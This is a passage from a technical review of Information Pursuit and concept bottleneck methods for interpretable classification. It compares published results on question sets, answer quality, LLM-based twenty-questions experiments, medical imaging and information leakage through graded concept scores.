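The gains so far were computed from known probabilities. In practice a program has to estimate these from data, and counting matching examples soon leaves too few for a reliable estimate. If each answer halves the number of photographs that match the answers so far, only about a dozen of the bird collection's 11,788 photographs remain after ten answers, spread over several species. An ordinary decision tree fitted to the counts becomes unreliable at depth for the same reason.

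Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead trained a generative model, which learns how labels and answers occur together and can estimate the probability of combinations it has never seen. Earlier versions of the method assumed that the answers are independent once the label is known. That is unrealistic, because a shadow across one flycatcher makes both its wings and its back look dark. The 2022 model adds a list of hidden numbers z for such shared influences, and assumes independence only when both the label and z are known:

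p(all answers, z, y) = p(y) × p(z) × product over questions of p(answer | z, y).

A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and rebuild them, supplies the last factor.

To choose the next question, the program needs values of z that fit the history. It finds them with the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which repeatedly applies

new z = z + η × (direction in which the history becomes more probable) + √(2η) × random noise.

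The middle term pulls z towards values that explain the answers so far, and the noise keeps the program from settling on a single explanation. For each candidate question, the program averages the network's predictions over these values to get the joint probabilities of answer and label, then uses them to compute the gain. It asks the question with the largest gain, adds the answer to the history, and repeats. The bird experiment used 12,000 samples at each step.

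### Learning the strategy directly

All that sampling is slow. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, measured about 47 seconds per question on handwritten digits. At five questions per image, a test set of 10,000 digits would take nearly four weeks. Their alternative avoids computing gains at all. One neural network, the querier, takes a history and returns the next question. A second, the classifier, takes the history with the new answer added and returns label probabilities. The researchers train both to minimise

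average over inputs X and histories S of KL( p(Y | X) ‖ classifier's probabilities given S and the new answer ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For training purposes this amounts to the ordinary classification loss, which penalises the classifier for giving the true label a low probability.

The loss leads to the right question because, for any fixed history, it splits into two parts:

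loss = (information still missing after the new answer) + (the classifier's own error).

The missing information is the total information that the input holds about the label, given the history, minus the gain of the chosen question. The total is the same for every question, so if the classifier makes no error, the question with the largest gain has the lowest loss. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the best possible pair of networks follows Information Pursuit exactly, provided the training histories include every history that the strategy can reach.

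The histories that matter are the ones a trained querier would produce, which are not available before training. Training therefore begins with random histories. For each input, the program draws a number between zero and the size of the question set and reveals that many randomly chosen answers. In a second phase, the current querier generates the histories, so that the networks are trained on the kind they will receive in use.

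The trained querier needs 0.11 seconds per question on the digits, about 400 times faster, which cuts the four weeks to an hour and a half. But the proof applies to ideal networks, which real ones only approximate. On five image and text collections, the trained querier's accuracy for a given number of questions was close to the generative version's, slightly lower on three and higher on two.

The differences were larger in medical diagnosis, where each question asks about a symptom. On synthetic patients with 200 possible diseases, the two-network method was right 68.1% of the time after 20 questions, compared with 55.6% for a method based on a generative model. On two real datasets with only about 500 training cases each, the generative method did better, at 72.6% to 70.6% and 81.1% to 80.6%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had predicted that generative models would do better with little data.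 These leads are too small to confirm this, and the second is well within the variation between training runs.

The querier's only input is the previous questions and their answers, so the method works with any source of questions and answers. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) used GPT-3 to write the questions and CLIP to answer them, and trained the method's two networks to choose the order.

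### Prediction sets for language models

A language model can act as the classifier without training for the task. It takes the questions and answers so far as input, and a program converts its scores for the possible next words into label probabilities. These probabilities are often much too confident or not confident enough. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, the entropy computed from them stayed roughly constant through a game of twenty questions, although it should have fallen as answers came in.

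The method proposed there replaces entropy with the size of a prediction set. This is the set of all labels whose score exceeds a threshold, and a separate group of calibration examples determines the threshold. With an error rate α of 0.1, the set should contain the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the scores themselves are badly wrong as probabilities. A model that is unsure needs a large set to achieve this. The connection with entropy is the inequality

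H(Y | answers) < λ + (1 − α′) × log₂(average size of the set),

where α′ is slightly smaller than α, and λ depends on α, the number of labels and the number of calibration examples. At each step, the strategy asks the question expected to give the smallest sets.

The inequality is loose. With 20 labels, 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, λ is about 1.04 bits, so up to about one bit of uncertainty could remain even if every set contained a single label. The researchers are therefore wrong to treat single-label sets as equivalent to zero entropy. λ is the same for every question, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. But the question with the lowest upper bound on entropy may not have the lowest entropy.

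Two approximations make the method practical. First, the program uses one threshold for each length of history, because 85 questions allow over half a million sequences of three, too many for each history to have its own threshold. It calibrates these thresholds on random histories or on ones that a language model produced, so the 90% guarantee holds on average over histories of that kind, which may differ from the ones the strategy itself creates. Second, the program estimates each average set size from only four sampled animals, although using one, two or eight made little difference.

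The stopping rule also differs. The estimates settle above zero, so the program stops when they are nearly the same for every question. At the start of the exclusive-or problem, no question is informative on its own, so the estimates would also be the same. The program would then stop too early, just as it would if it stopped at zero gain.

The main experiment was a game in which one language model thought of one of 20 animals and another had up to 20 questions to identify it. The questions came either from a closed set of 85 annotated attributes or from the guessing model itself. Answers were either "yes" or "no" or a full sentence. The comparison included Uncertainty of Thought, an earlier method that simulates up to three questions ahead. These are the results for the model Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five runs:

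| Questions | Answers | Method | Success rate | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | yes/no | Uncertainty of Thought | 57% | 13.6 |
| Model's own | yes/no | Information Pursuit | 31% | 11.4 |
| Model's own | yes/no | Conformal version | 37% | 11.9 |
| Model's own | sentences | Information Pursuit | 65% | 10.0 |
| Model's own | sentences | Conformal version | 83% | 10.6 |
| 85 attributes | yes/no | Information Pursuit | 29% | 10.7 |
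| 85 attributes | yes/no | Conformal version | 29% | 11.3 |
| 85 attributes | sentences | Information Pursuit | 71% | 13.8 |
| 85 attributes | sentences | Conformal version | 83% | 8.9 |

The conformal version clearly helped when the answers were sentences, but made little or no difference when they were yes/no. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* claims that it beat ordinary Information Pursuit in all four settings, but with the 85 attributes both succeeded 29% of the time. Changing from yes/no answers to sentences mattered far more than changing the method, which is discouraging for explanations made of yes/no questions.

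Uncertainty of Thought did best with yes/no answers, which fits the argument for looking ahead, but some of its lead may come from asking more questions before stopping. Its averages imply that its unsuccessful games ran to the limit of 20 questions, while those under the conformal method ended after about twelve.

Greedy choice may not be the cause of the poor yes/no results. The 85 attributes come from the same collection as the 2024 experiment, where greedy choice with exact probabilities identified any of 50 animals in 5.73 questions on average. Here there were only 20 animals, yet the strategy asked about twice as many questions and usually failed. The answers contained enough information, so the language model must have had trouble estimating which questions were useful, combining the answers, or both.

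With the closed set, the conformal version also beat both Information Pursuit and random questions on Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-small. When these models wrote their own questions, it did no better than asking the model what to ask next. The researchers attribute this to calibration. The models often guessed the animal early, and once a history contained something like "Is it a dolphin? Yes", the model was almost certain. Thresholds calibrated on such histories jumped towards 1 and were no longer a useful measure of uncertainty.

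A second experiment used questions from American medical licensing exams, each with four possible answers. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B played the doctor and another played the patient. The conformal version was more accurate than Information Pursuit at every step in internal medicine (290 cases) and paediatrics (217), but about as accurate in neurology (108). Each specialty was split into thirds, so neurology had 36 cases for calibration, and its prediction sets contained the right answer less often than intended.

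The medical setting was also easier than a real consultation. When all patients shared one question set, the patient model couldn't answer many of the questions, so the researchers built a separate set for each patient by turning every fact in the case description into a question. The doctor model could therefore ask about serum ferritin, for example, only if the case description gave a ferritin level, whereas a real doctor has to decide whether to order the test.

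## How much do results change with the question set?

In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Information Pursuit on five datasets, using three kinds of question. For handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing, each question revealed a patch of 3 × 3 black-or-white pixels. For birds, the questions were the 312 expert attributes, and for news headlines, they were whether each of 1,000 words occurred. The table compares Information Pursuit's accuracy with that of two ordinary networks, one given the answers to all the questions and the other given the original image or text.

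| | Digits | Japanese characters | Clothing | Birds | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 5.2 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 199.3 |
| Information Pursuit | 96.8% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 76.7% | 71.2% |
| Network given every answer | 99.2% | 95.1% | 88.4% | 76.3% | 71.5% |
| Network given the raw input | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 82.7% | 86.5% |
| Strategy gap (points) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
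| Question-set gap (points) | 0.7 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 15.0 |

### Two gaps

The strategy gap is the difference between Information Pursuit and the network that has every answer. Both use the same questions and answers, so the gap measures what is lost by asking only some of the questions. The question-set gap is the difference between the two networks. Neither network chooses questions, so this gap measures the information missing from the answers.

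Information Pursuit lost almost no accuracy by stopping early on birds and headlines, although it used less than 5% of the bird questions and about 20% of the words. On the three image collections, it lost two to four points. Most of that loss comes from stopping early, because the generative model behind Information Pursuit came within a point of the network when both had every answer. The researchers stopped roughly where accuracy leveled off as explanations grew longer, so allowing even longer explanations could narrow the gap.

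Even with a good question set, accuracy depends on the method. Ordinary decision trees using the same questions were 5 to 13 points less accurate than Information Pursuit.

For clothing, birds and headlines, the question-set gap is by far the larger of the two, and a better strategy could not close it. But the gap also has causes other than the questions. For the image collections, the patches together cover the whole black-and-white picture, so the gap reflects the loss of grey tones and the difference between a small four-layer network and the best published ones. For birds, a trained detector supplied the answers, so its mistakes add to the gap. For headlines, the network given the raw text was BERT, a large language model already trained on a great deal of other text, while the network given the answers had a single hidden layer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the 15-point gap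 to the loss of word order, which probably explains most of it, but they didn't test BERT on the same 1,000 words without their order.

Like the completeness score, the gaps compare accuracies against the true labels, so they don't show how often the two classifiers agree.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on how much information each answer carries. The answer to a typical word question is almost always "no" and carries at most about 0.07 bits. Choosing among ten topics can take up to 3.3 bits, or at least 47 such answers. Information Pursuit picks more informative words than the typical one, but it still needed 125 questions for the travel headline about New York. Many bird attributes apply to a fair share of the species, so a single answer can rule out dozens of species.

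### Expert questions and machine-written ones

*Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* used two sets of bird questions, with CLIP answering both. One set contained the 312 expert attributes. The other contained 518 questions that GPT-3 produced when asked to list the useful visual attributes of each species.

The two sets gave similar accuracy up to about 16 questions per photograph, so the choice between them hardly mattered for short explanations. After 96 questions, GPT-3's set was about 7% better. The classifier mostly selected questions about colour from the expert set, while from GPT-3's it also selected questions about bill shapes and patterns such as "mottled", which help to separate similar species.

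This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the questions, because CLIP may match GPT-3's phrases to photographs better than it matches the wording of the expert attributes. CLIP also answered with numerical scores, which can carry more information than a yes or no.

In another experiment in the same work, CLIP reached 63.6% accuracy on the birds using GPT-3's questions, compared with the 76.7% reported in 2022. Both the question set and the answerer differ between these results, and the researchers attribute the lower figure to CLIP's weakness on fine details.

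A larger question set doesn't necessarily make explanations longer. With three sets of 24,960 to 46,845 questions, Information Pursuit needed 2% to 5% as many questions as LaBo, a concept bottleneck method, to reach comparable accuracy. Both methods used the same questions and CLIP's scores.

Duplicate questions and questions with the same answer on every input can stay in such sets, because the strategy will never choose them. The researchers argue that this holds for all useless questions, but it does not hold for questions that name a class. "Is it a blue jay?" is worth only about 0.05 bits when 200 species are equally likely, but a full bit when only a blue jay and one other species remain. The strategy could well ask it at that point, and the explanation would then end by stating the label instead of giving a reason for it.

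### Learning the questions

A developer can also use the training data to choose the questions. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) select fewer than 1,000 short phrases for each task from a pool of about 300,000 written by language models.

CLIP represents every phrase as a point in a space where similar meanings are close together. Each question in the set has a movable point in this space, and its wording is the phrase in the pool nearest to that point. Training moves the points to reduce the classifier's error, so a question's wording changes when a different phrase becomes the nearest. Choosing the nearest phrase gives training no useful slope to follow, so the method computes each adjustment as if that step had not happened.

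Training alternates between four updates to the networks that choose questions and predict labels, with the questions fixed, and one update to the questions, with the networks fixed. The alternation is needed because the choosing network returns only the number of a question. If question 17 changes from "reins" to "zebra stripes", what the network has learned about when to ask question 17 is out of date. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, alternating gave 95.1% accuracy with ten questions, compared with 87.0% for updating everything at once. On the other five datasets, alternating changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.2 percentage points.

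When CLIP answered the questions, the learned question sets were more accurate on all six collections than sets of the same size that a language model had written for the task. This held whether training started from the language model's set, random phrases or a spread of typical ones. Accuracy differed by no more than five points between the three starting sets, and none was consistently best. The learned sets were still less accurate than a network that used CLIP's image features directly. A language model wrote the baselines that Kolek and colleagues describe as handcrafted, so the experiment doesn't compare learned questions with the expert bird attributes.

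The explanations stay readable because every question has to be a phrase from the pool and every answer has to be yes or no. The table gives the accuracy with both restrictions and with each one removed.

| Collection | Questions asked | Both restrictions | Numerical answers allowed | Any point allowed as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
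| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.2% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 50 | 84.0% | 87.7% | 84.9% |
| Birds | 100 | 74.5% | 81.7% | 77.5% |
| Cars | 100 | 82.4% | 87.2% | 82.1% |

On the four harder collections, requiring yes/no answers lowered scores by four to seven points, a larger drop than requiring real phrases caused. For cars, requiring real phrases did not lower the score.

A readable phrase can still make a poor question. One question changed from "wide mouth" to "feeding mouth" to "freight maul", which means very little. Others became "station wagon body" and "tractor trailer rig", which are almost class names if the classes include cars and trucks.

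Using the language model's question sets also changes the answers slightly, even though CLIP answers the questions in every set. For each image, the method returns "yes" for questions whose CLIP scores are above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores in the set. Suppose an image's scores run from 0.15 to 0.25 and "wings" scores 0.21. The midpoint is 0.20, so the answer is "yes". Adding a question that scores 0.29 raises the midpoint to 0.22, which changes the answer for "wings" to "no" for the same image.

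### Questions from radiology reports

*IP-CRR* takes its questions from the same kind of document it classifies. The researchers started with about 590,000 facts that a language model had extracted from chest radiology reports. They grouped these facts by meaning, kept the one nearest the centre of each group, and removed near-duplicates, which left 520 facts, such as "moderate size hiatal hernia". The language model Flan-T5-large then judged whether each fact held for each report, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" is needed because a report may not mention something the X-ray shows, such as the heart.

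The researchers then trained a classifier for each of six findings and tested each one on 39,613 examinations. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every report with the finding above every report without it. A random ranking would score about the same as the proportion of reports that have the finding. CXR-BERT is a neural network for radiology text. The researchers trained either all of its layers further or only the last one.

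| Finding | CXR-BERT, all layers | CXR-BERT, last layer | Flan-T5 asked directly | Concept bottleneck | IP-CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.984 | 0.900 | 0.527 | 0.947 | 0.972 |
| Calcified aorta | 0.992 | 0.361 | 0.073 | 0.345 | 0.578 |
| Support devices | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.445 | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.964 | 0.864 | 0.380 | 0.791 | 0.892 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.962 | 0.945 | 0.616 | 0.874 | 0.925 |
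| Pneumonia | 0.641 | 0.449 | 0.190 | 0.432 | 0.468 |

IP-CRR beat the concept bottleneck model on every finding and the last-layer version of CXR-BERT on four. These scores use all 520 questions, so they don't measure performance with short explanations. For lung opacity, the classifier scored nearly 0.95 with 30 questions and 0.97 with 100. For most findings, it needed fewer than 150 of the 520 questions to reach 95% confidence, but that is still a long list for a doctor to read.

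IP-CRR had every answer here, so the gap between it and the fully trained CXR-BERT comes mostly from the question set. The gap is about 0.01 for lung opacity and support devices but 0.41 for a calcified aorta. The researchers attribute the differences to CXR-BERT's larger and more complex network, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same small network did almost as well on two other findings.

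The 520 facts may not include a suitable one. The selection favours facts that represent the reports as a whole and doesn't ensure that each finding has a relevant question. Flan-T5 may also answer such questions poorly. When asked directly about a calcified aorta, it did about as well as a model that always answers "yes" would if 7% of the reports had the finding. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A simple test would be to add one question about calcification and have a radiologist check a sample of the answers.

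### The same questions with different answerers

Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024), in *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, kept the questions fixed and varied the model that answered them, comparing CLIP, the large model BLIP-2 and a small network they had trained with help from GPT and CLIP. To check the answers, they hand-labelled 2,500 image-question pairs for each of five datasets.

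On birds, the small network answered 80% of questions correctly, the better version of BLIP-2 70%, and CLIP 56% after its answers were converted to yes or no. Explanations based on the small network also needed far fewer questions to reach a given accuracy than those based on BLIP-2. On CIFAR-100, where BLIP-2 was right 87% of the time and the small network 80%, BLIP-2 gave higher accuracy once explanations were long enough. CLIP did worse than the small network on all five collections, apart from some very short explanations on CIFAR-10. So with the same questions, better answers generally made explanations shorter and more accurate.

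High accuracy with a learned question set is weak evidence that the explanations are true of the image. One of the yes/no conversions in the test above was the midpoint rule that Kolek and colleagues use, and its answers were right 56% of the time on birds and 54% on CIFAR-100. Kolek and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP and different questions, so their answers may be better. But their training rewards a question whenever CLIP's answers to it help to predict the label, whether or not the answers are true. In their own example, the classifier correctly identifies a jellyfish after CLIP answers "yes" to "anemone" and to "UFO".

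More recent work with general vision-language models is discouraging too. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) had language models write a decision tree for each of four image collections, and people corrected the trees. GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and LLaMA-3.2 11B then answered the questions one at a time. In all 12 combinations of model and collection, following the tree was less accurate than showing the model the image and the list of classes and asking for the class, by 3.9 to 65.1 points.

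Each class has its own end point in these trees, so a model that always chose the right branch would always reach the right class. The results for GPT-4o suggest that mistakes on individual questions account for most of its lost accuracy. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often every answer on a path would be right if mistakes were independent, calculated by raising the accuracy per answer to the power of the number of questions.

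| Collection | Asked for the class | Tree | Accuracy per answer | Questions per image | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 71.1% | 57.7% | 89.0% | 3.6 | 66% |
| Digits | 91.5% | 34.6% | 68.3% | 2.5 | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 76% |
| Everyday objects | 72.8% | 46.7% | 88.2% | 6.3 | 45% |

This calculation is rough because the accuracy per answer comes from only about 20 images per collection and the number of questions is averaged over all three models. It is still close to the actual result in three of the four cases.

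Mesabah and colleagues also asked the models the same questions with the class name in place of the image. GPT-4o's answers then matched the tree's 88.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% when it had only the image. The difference suggests that GPT-4o can often answer correctly from the class name but fails to detect the feature in the picture. The mistakes that remain with the name are partly due to the questions. For example, the names of several arrow signs don't specify what the sign looks like.

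A wrong answer in a tree permanently removes the correct class, whereas in Information Pursuit it only shifts the probabilities, so the classifier can recover. In one of Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal's examples, the answerer wrongly said that a great white shark doesn't live near water. The classifier asked several questions to check for a snake, then asked about marine animals and reached the right species. The *MYOPIA* results are therefore stronger evidence against fixed trees with unreliable answers than against questions in general. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.2 also date from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

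Across the four trees, the models answered 81.6% of the questions correctly when the classes split fairly evenly and 88.2% when one branch held most of the classes. The relationship is weak, but it matters for choosing questions, because the even splits that would be most informative if answered correctly may also be harder to answer. Information Pursuit avoids this problem if it computes the information gain from the answerer's actual answers, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did for the birds in 2022.

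### Removing and adding questions

*CBM-Bench* directly measures what questions contribute by removing them from trained concept bottleneck models. It sets concepts to zero, starting with the most useful. For the standard model on the bird photographs, the area under the accuracy curve is 0.097, which is roughly the model's average accuracy as concepts are removed. Adding the concepts back, again starting with the most useful, gives an area of 0.742.

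The low figure probably exaggerates how much information the missing concepts held. Setting "yellow belly" to zero answers the question "no" instead of removing it, because the model also receives zero when a concept is absent. The model also cannot learn to use the remaining concepts instead.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using artificial data. The researchers generated pictures of robots that belong to one of two types according to a known rule about body parts, such as whether the feet are pointy or flat. One question set matches the rule. The other is what annotators might write after seeing only some of the robots. It asks about each of the six foot shapes in the training pictures instead of whether the feet are pointy. The test pictures contain ten shapes. The researchers trained a separate concept bottleneck model for each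 set and tested each model both with its detectors' answers and with every answer corrected.

| Question set | Detectors' answers | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Lists six foot shapes | 77.6% | 85.7% |

Wrong answers lower accuracy by about eight points with either question set, and the worse set lowers it by six to seven points whether or not the answers are corrected. An ordinary network trained on the pictures was 88% accurate. The corrected question-based model was more accurate than this network with the better set and less accurate with the worse one. None of the experiments on real photographs separates the effects of wrong answers and question choice as clearly.

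Almost all the loss in accuracy came from the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar foot shape. The correct answer to all six foot questions is "no" for these robots, whether their feet are pointy or flat, so two robots that differ only in having pointy or flat feet are in the same cell. With every question answered correctly, the model was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 91% when it used the question set that matches the rule. For robots with familiar foot shapes, the figures were 92% and 93%. A developer who tested only on familiar shapes would have had little reason to suspect that a question was missing.

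Skirzyński and colleagues also tried question sets that a language model or CLIP chose, and accuracy without corrections was 73% to 74%. But the models using these sets had a different design and learned from automatic labels, so the questions may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, adding concepts one at a time until a simple model matches an existing network. In each round, the method finds the inputs where the two differ most, then the parts of those inputs that affect the network's output but not yet the simple model's. Among the concepts active in those parts, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. On six image datasets and two text datasets, the resulting models stayed close to the original network's accuracy with far fewer concepts than earlier methods that also need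 no human labels. The concepts are numerical activations that are named only after being selected, so the result doesn't directly apply to yes/no questions.

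## Do the recorded answers carry only what the questions ask?

A list of questions and answers can always lead to the right output and still mislead its reader. Some of the answers may be false. An answer may also carry information about the output beyond what its question covers, which researchers call leakage. If the program that picks the questions has access to the input, its choice of questions can reveal the output regardless of the answers.

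### Wrong and doubtful answers

As the melanoma examples showed, a classifier can reach the correct diagnosis through wrong answers. For instance, if a detector for irregular streaks responds to the uneven colour of melanomas, its "yes" is good evidence of melanoma even for lesions without streaks.

One response is to avoid questions that the detector is unsure about. Nahiduzzaman, Tennakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis*, added this to the version of Information Pursuit in which a trained querier picks the questions. For each image, their program hides questions whose answers are too uncertain. One measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the answer, with a cut-off of 0.95 bits, which hides a question when the detector's probability of "yes" is between about 37% and 63%.

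The other measure comes from running the detector many times with random parts switched off. If p is the probability of "yes" in one run, then

doubt = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first term is meant to capture ambiguity in the image, and the second is meant to capture uncertainty in the detector itself. But their sum always equals m(1 − m), where m is the average of p, so the split between them doesn't affect the result. The differences from entropy that matter are the averaging over runs and the cut-off tuned separately for each dataset.

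The table shows accuracy, with the average number of questions in brackets. The last column shows the results when all the wrong answers, and only those, are hidden, which requires knowing the true answers.

| Dataset | Questions available | Usual method | Doubtful answers hidden | Wrong answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 (200 skin images) | 8 | 88.0% (8.0) | 92.1% (6.3) | 92.5% (6.1) |
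| Derm7pt (827 skin images) | 38 | 81.8% (26.8) | 83.5% (23.7) | 92.3% (18.4) |
| SkinCon (3,230 skin images) | 22 | 74.8% (17.9) | 75.8% (14.9) | 76.6% (14.5) |
| BrEaST (256 breast ultrasounds) | 7 | 87.6% (6.3) | 88.1% (6.6) | 89.4% (6.2) |

The middle method, which uses the second measure of doubt, improved accuracy on all four datasets, though by less than two points on three of them. Explanations became 11% shorter on average across these datasets, compared with the 20% given in the paper's abstract, and the ultrasound explanations became slightly longer. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell on Derm7pt and SkinCon. Hiding every wrong answer would add almost nine points on Derm7pt, so Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' conclusion that better estimates of doubt would add little is true only for the other three datasets.

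The method can only catch mistakes where the detector's uncertainty is high. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one has the higher uncertainty about 96% of the time on PH2 but only 85% on Derm7pt.

A 2026 revision of the paper gives the querier a measure of how doubtful every answer is, instead of hiding the doubtful ones, and penalises the querier during training for picking unreliable questions. It also changes the stopping rule. In one malignant breast ultrasound, the usual method started with an informative answer, then asked two questions that the detector answered wrongly, and ended with "benign". The revised method started with two answers the detector was confident about and reached "malignant". On knee X-rays, where the detector was poor, the revised method reached 60.2% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the usual method with every answer and 51.3% when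 doubtful answers were hidden.

### How a graded answer leaks

Many detectors record a number such as 0.83 instead of "yes". Suppose a classifier must distinguish great crested flycatchers from tropical kingbirds, which both have yellow bellies, and the question set includes belly colour but not back colour. With yes/no questions, both species get the same answers. If they are equally common, no rule based on those answers can be right more than half the time.

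Now suppose the detector records 0.83 for flycatchers and 0.84 for kingbirds. The classifier can then tell the two apart every time, but its explanation for "flycatcher" is that the belly is yellow, which is just as true of the kingbird.

A number with three decimal places can take 500 values above one half, so a single answer that everyone would read as "yes" could identify any of 200 species. A plain "yes" can't encode the species this way. A yes/no detector could still separate the two species by wrongly returning "no" for kingbirds, but anyone who looked at the bird could see the error.

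A missing question makes leakage more likely because it leaves the classifier with errors that only leaked information can remove. Developers sometimes train the detector and the classifier together, to minimise

label loss + λ × answer loss,

where λ sets how much the accuracy of the answers matters. If the set includes a question about back colour, honest answers can bring the label loss to zero, and training gains nothing by distorting the answer about the belly. Without that question, honest answers leave one bit of uncertainty about each of these photographs. Recording 0.83 instead of 0.84 adds less than 0.02 bits to the answer loss and can save a whole bit of label loss, so λ would have to be very large to prevent it.

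Training the detector separately removes this incentive but not all leakage. A detector may be more confident about yellow bellies on species it has seen more often, and a classifier trained on its numbers can learn to use that difference in confidence. Some of the accuracy that Kolek and colleagues gained by allowing numerical answers may be leakage, although a number can legitimately reflect how yellow a belly is.

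### Random concepts

Leakage can be extreme in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add concepts to an existing network. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the values in one of the network's layers, and a new classifier predicts the label from the scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned weights with random numbers, so the scores had no meaning. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random scores and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random scores. The results were similar on a bird dataset and two others.

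This works because the scores together can preserve the whole layer. Suppose a layer has 512 values but they vary in only 20 independent directions. Twenty random sums then give 20 equations in 20 unknowns, which almost certainly have exactly one solution. In general, if the layer's values are a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers, and the scores are c = Pa, where P is a random matrix with at least m rows, then

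a = U(PU)†c,

where † marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves the equations. The new classifier can recover a and then apply the original network's last step. Real layers probably vary along a curved surface, not in a few straight directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that a modest number of random scores can be enough there too, if the classifier is sufficiently complex.

The recovery needs the exact numbers, so the proof doesn't apply to scores rounded to "yes" or "no". But hundreds of rounded random scores could still carry a lot of information about the label.

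The researchers checked what the scores mean using artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They trained the concept scores in several ways and fed them to two classifiers: one that learned from the scores, and a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the answers are right. Random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

| Training of the concept scores | Answers correct | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
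|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of images, true answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very different images, true answers | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of images, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Same kind of images, answers from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Same kind of images, answers from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost always right, regardless of what the scores meant, because it could learn how to use them. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rarely recognised these concepts. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most of the true answers are "no". This probably explains how the answers could be 85% correct but almost useless to the fixed rule.

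### Two causes and their remedies

The table illustrates the two failure cases that Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse. One is learning a concept from images unlike those in the task. "Striped" may look different in abstract patterns and in photographs of objects, even though the word means the same. With two further terms that the researchers treat as constant or negligible, they use the bound

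error on the task ≤ error on the training images + d/2 + further terms.

To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two collections of images apart. If its error rate is ε, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), which ranges from 0 when the classifier can only guess to 2 when it is always right. At d = 2, the bound guarantees nothing, because it allows an error of 100%. But d is still a good warning sign. Its correlation with the actual increase in error was above 0.9 for the artificial objects and above 0.85 for concepts transferred between the bird photographs and a general-purpose collection. Estimating d requires no concept labels for the task.

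The other cause is systematic errors in labels that come from a vision-language model. If the model reports a boat wherever it sees water, the "boat" score learns to detect water. Under standard assumptions about the scores and the loss, the learned weights are also the best weights for the true answers if

average of (given label − true answer) × (layer value) = 0

for every concept and every value in the layer. The reason is that training stops where the average of (prediction − given label) × (layer value) is zero. Putting the true answers in place of the given labels leaves exactly the average above.

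Errors unrelated to the layer's values therefore cancel out. The 25% random errors that the researchers give as an example don't quite meet this condition. A flip can only turn a true "yes" into "no" or a true "no" into "yes", so the errors depend on the true answer. Random flips move the scores towards one half but leave them on the correct side of it, which is enough to explain the 98%.

The paper offers ways to detect these failures and leaves repairing them to later work. Its measure of systematic errors requires true answers for a sample of images and can be a poor guide to which labels to use. The measure ranks Grounding DINO ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 because Grounding DINO's errors had the lowest average correlation with the layer's values (0.142, against 0.152 and 0.155). But the fixed rule did far worse with Grounding DINO's labels than with those from either of the other models.

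The fixed rule suggests a partial remedy for leakage, which is to train the second stage on true answers instead of the detector's scores. The second stage then cannot learn a code in those scores, but it will lose accuracy whenever the detector is wrong. Accurate answers alone do not prevent leakage. In the first row of the table, every answer was correct, yet the trained classifier still used leaked information, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 0 means none.

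### When a learned concept matches a human one

Marconato and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe the match between learned and human concepts in terms of cause and effect. They call this match alignment. In the simplest case, every human concept has at least one recorded value, and each value meets two conditions:

- The value stays the same when someone forcibly changes other properties of the input but leaves its own property alone.
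- On average, the value moves in only one direction as its own property increases.

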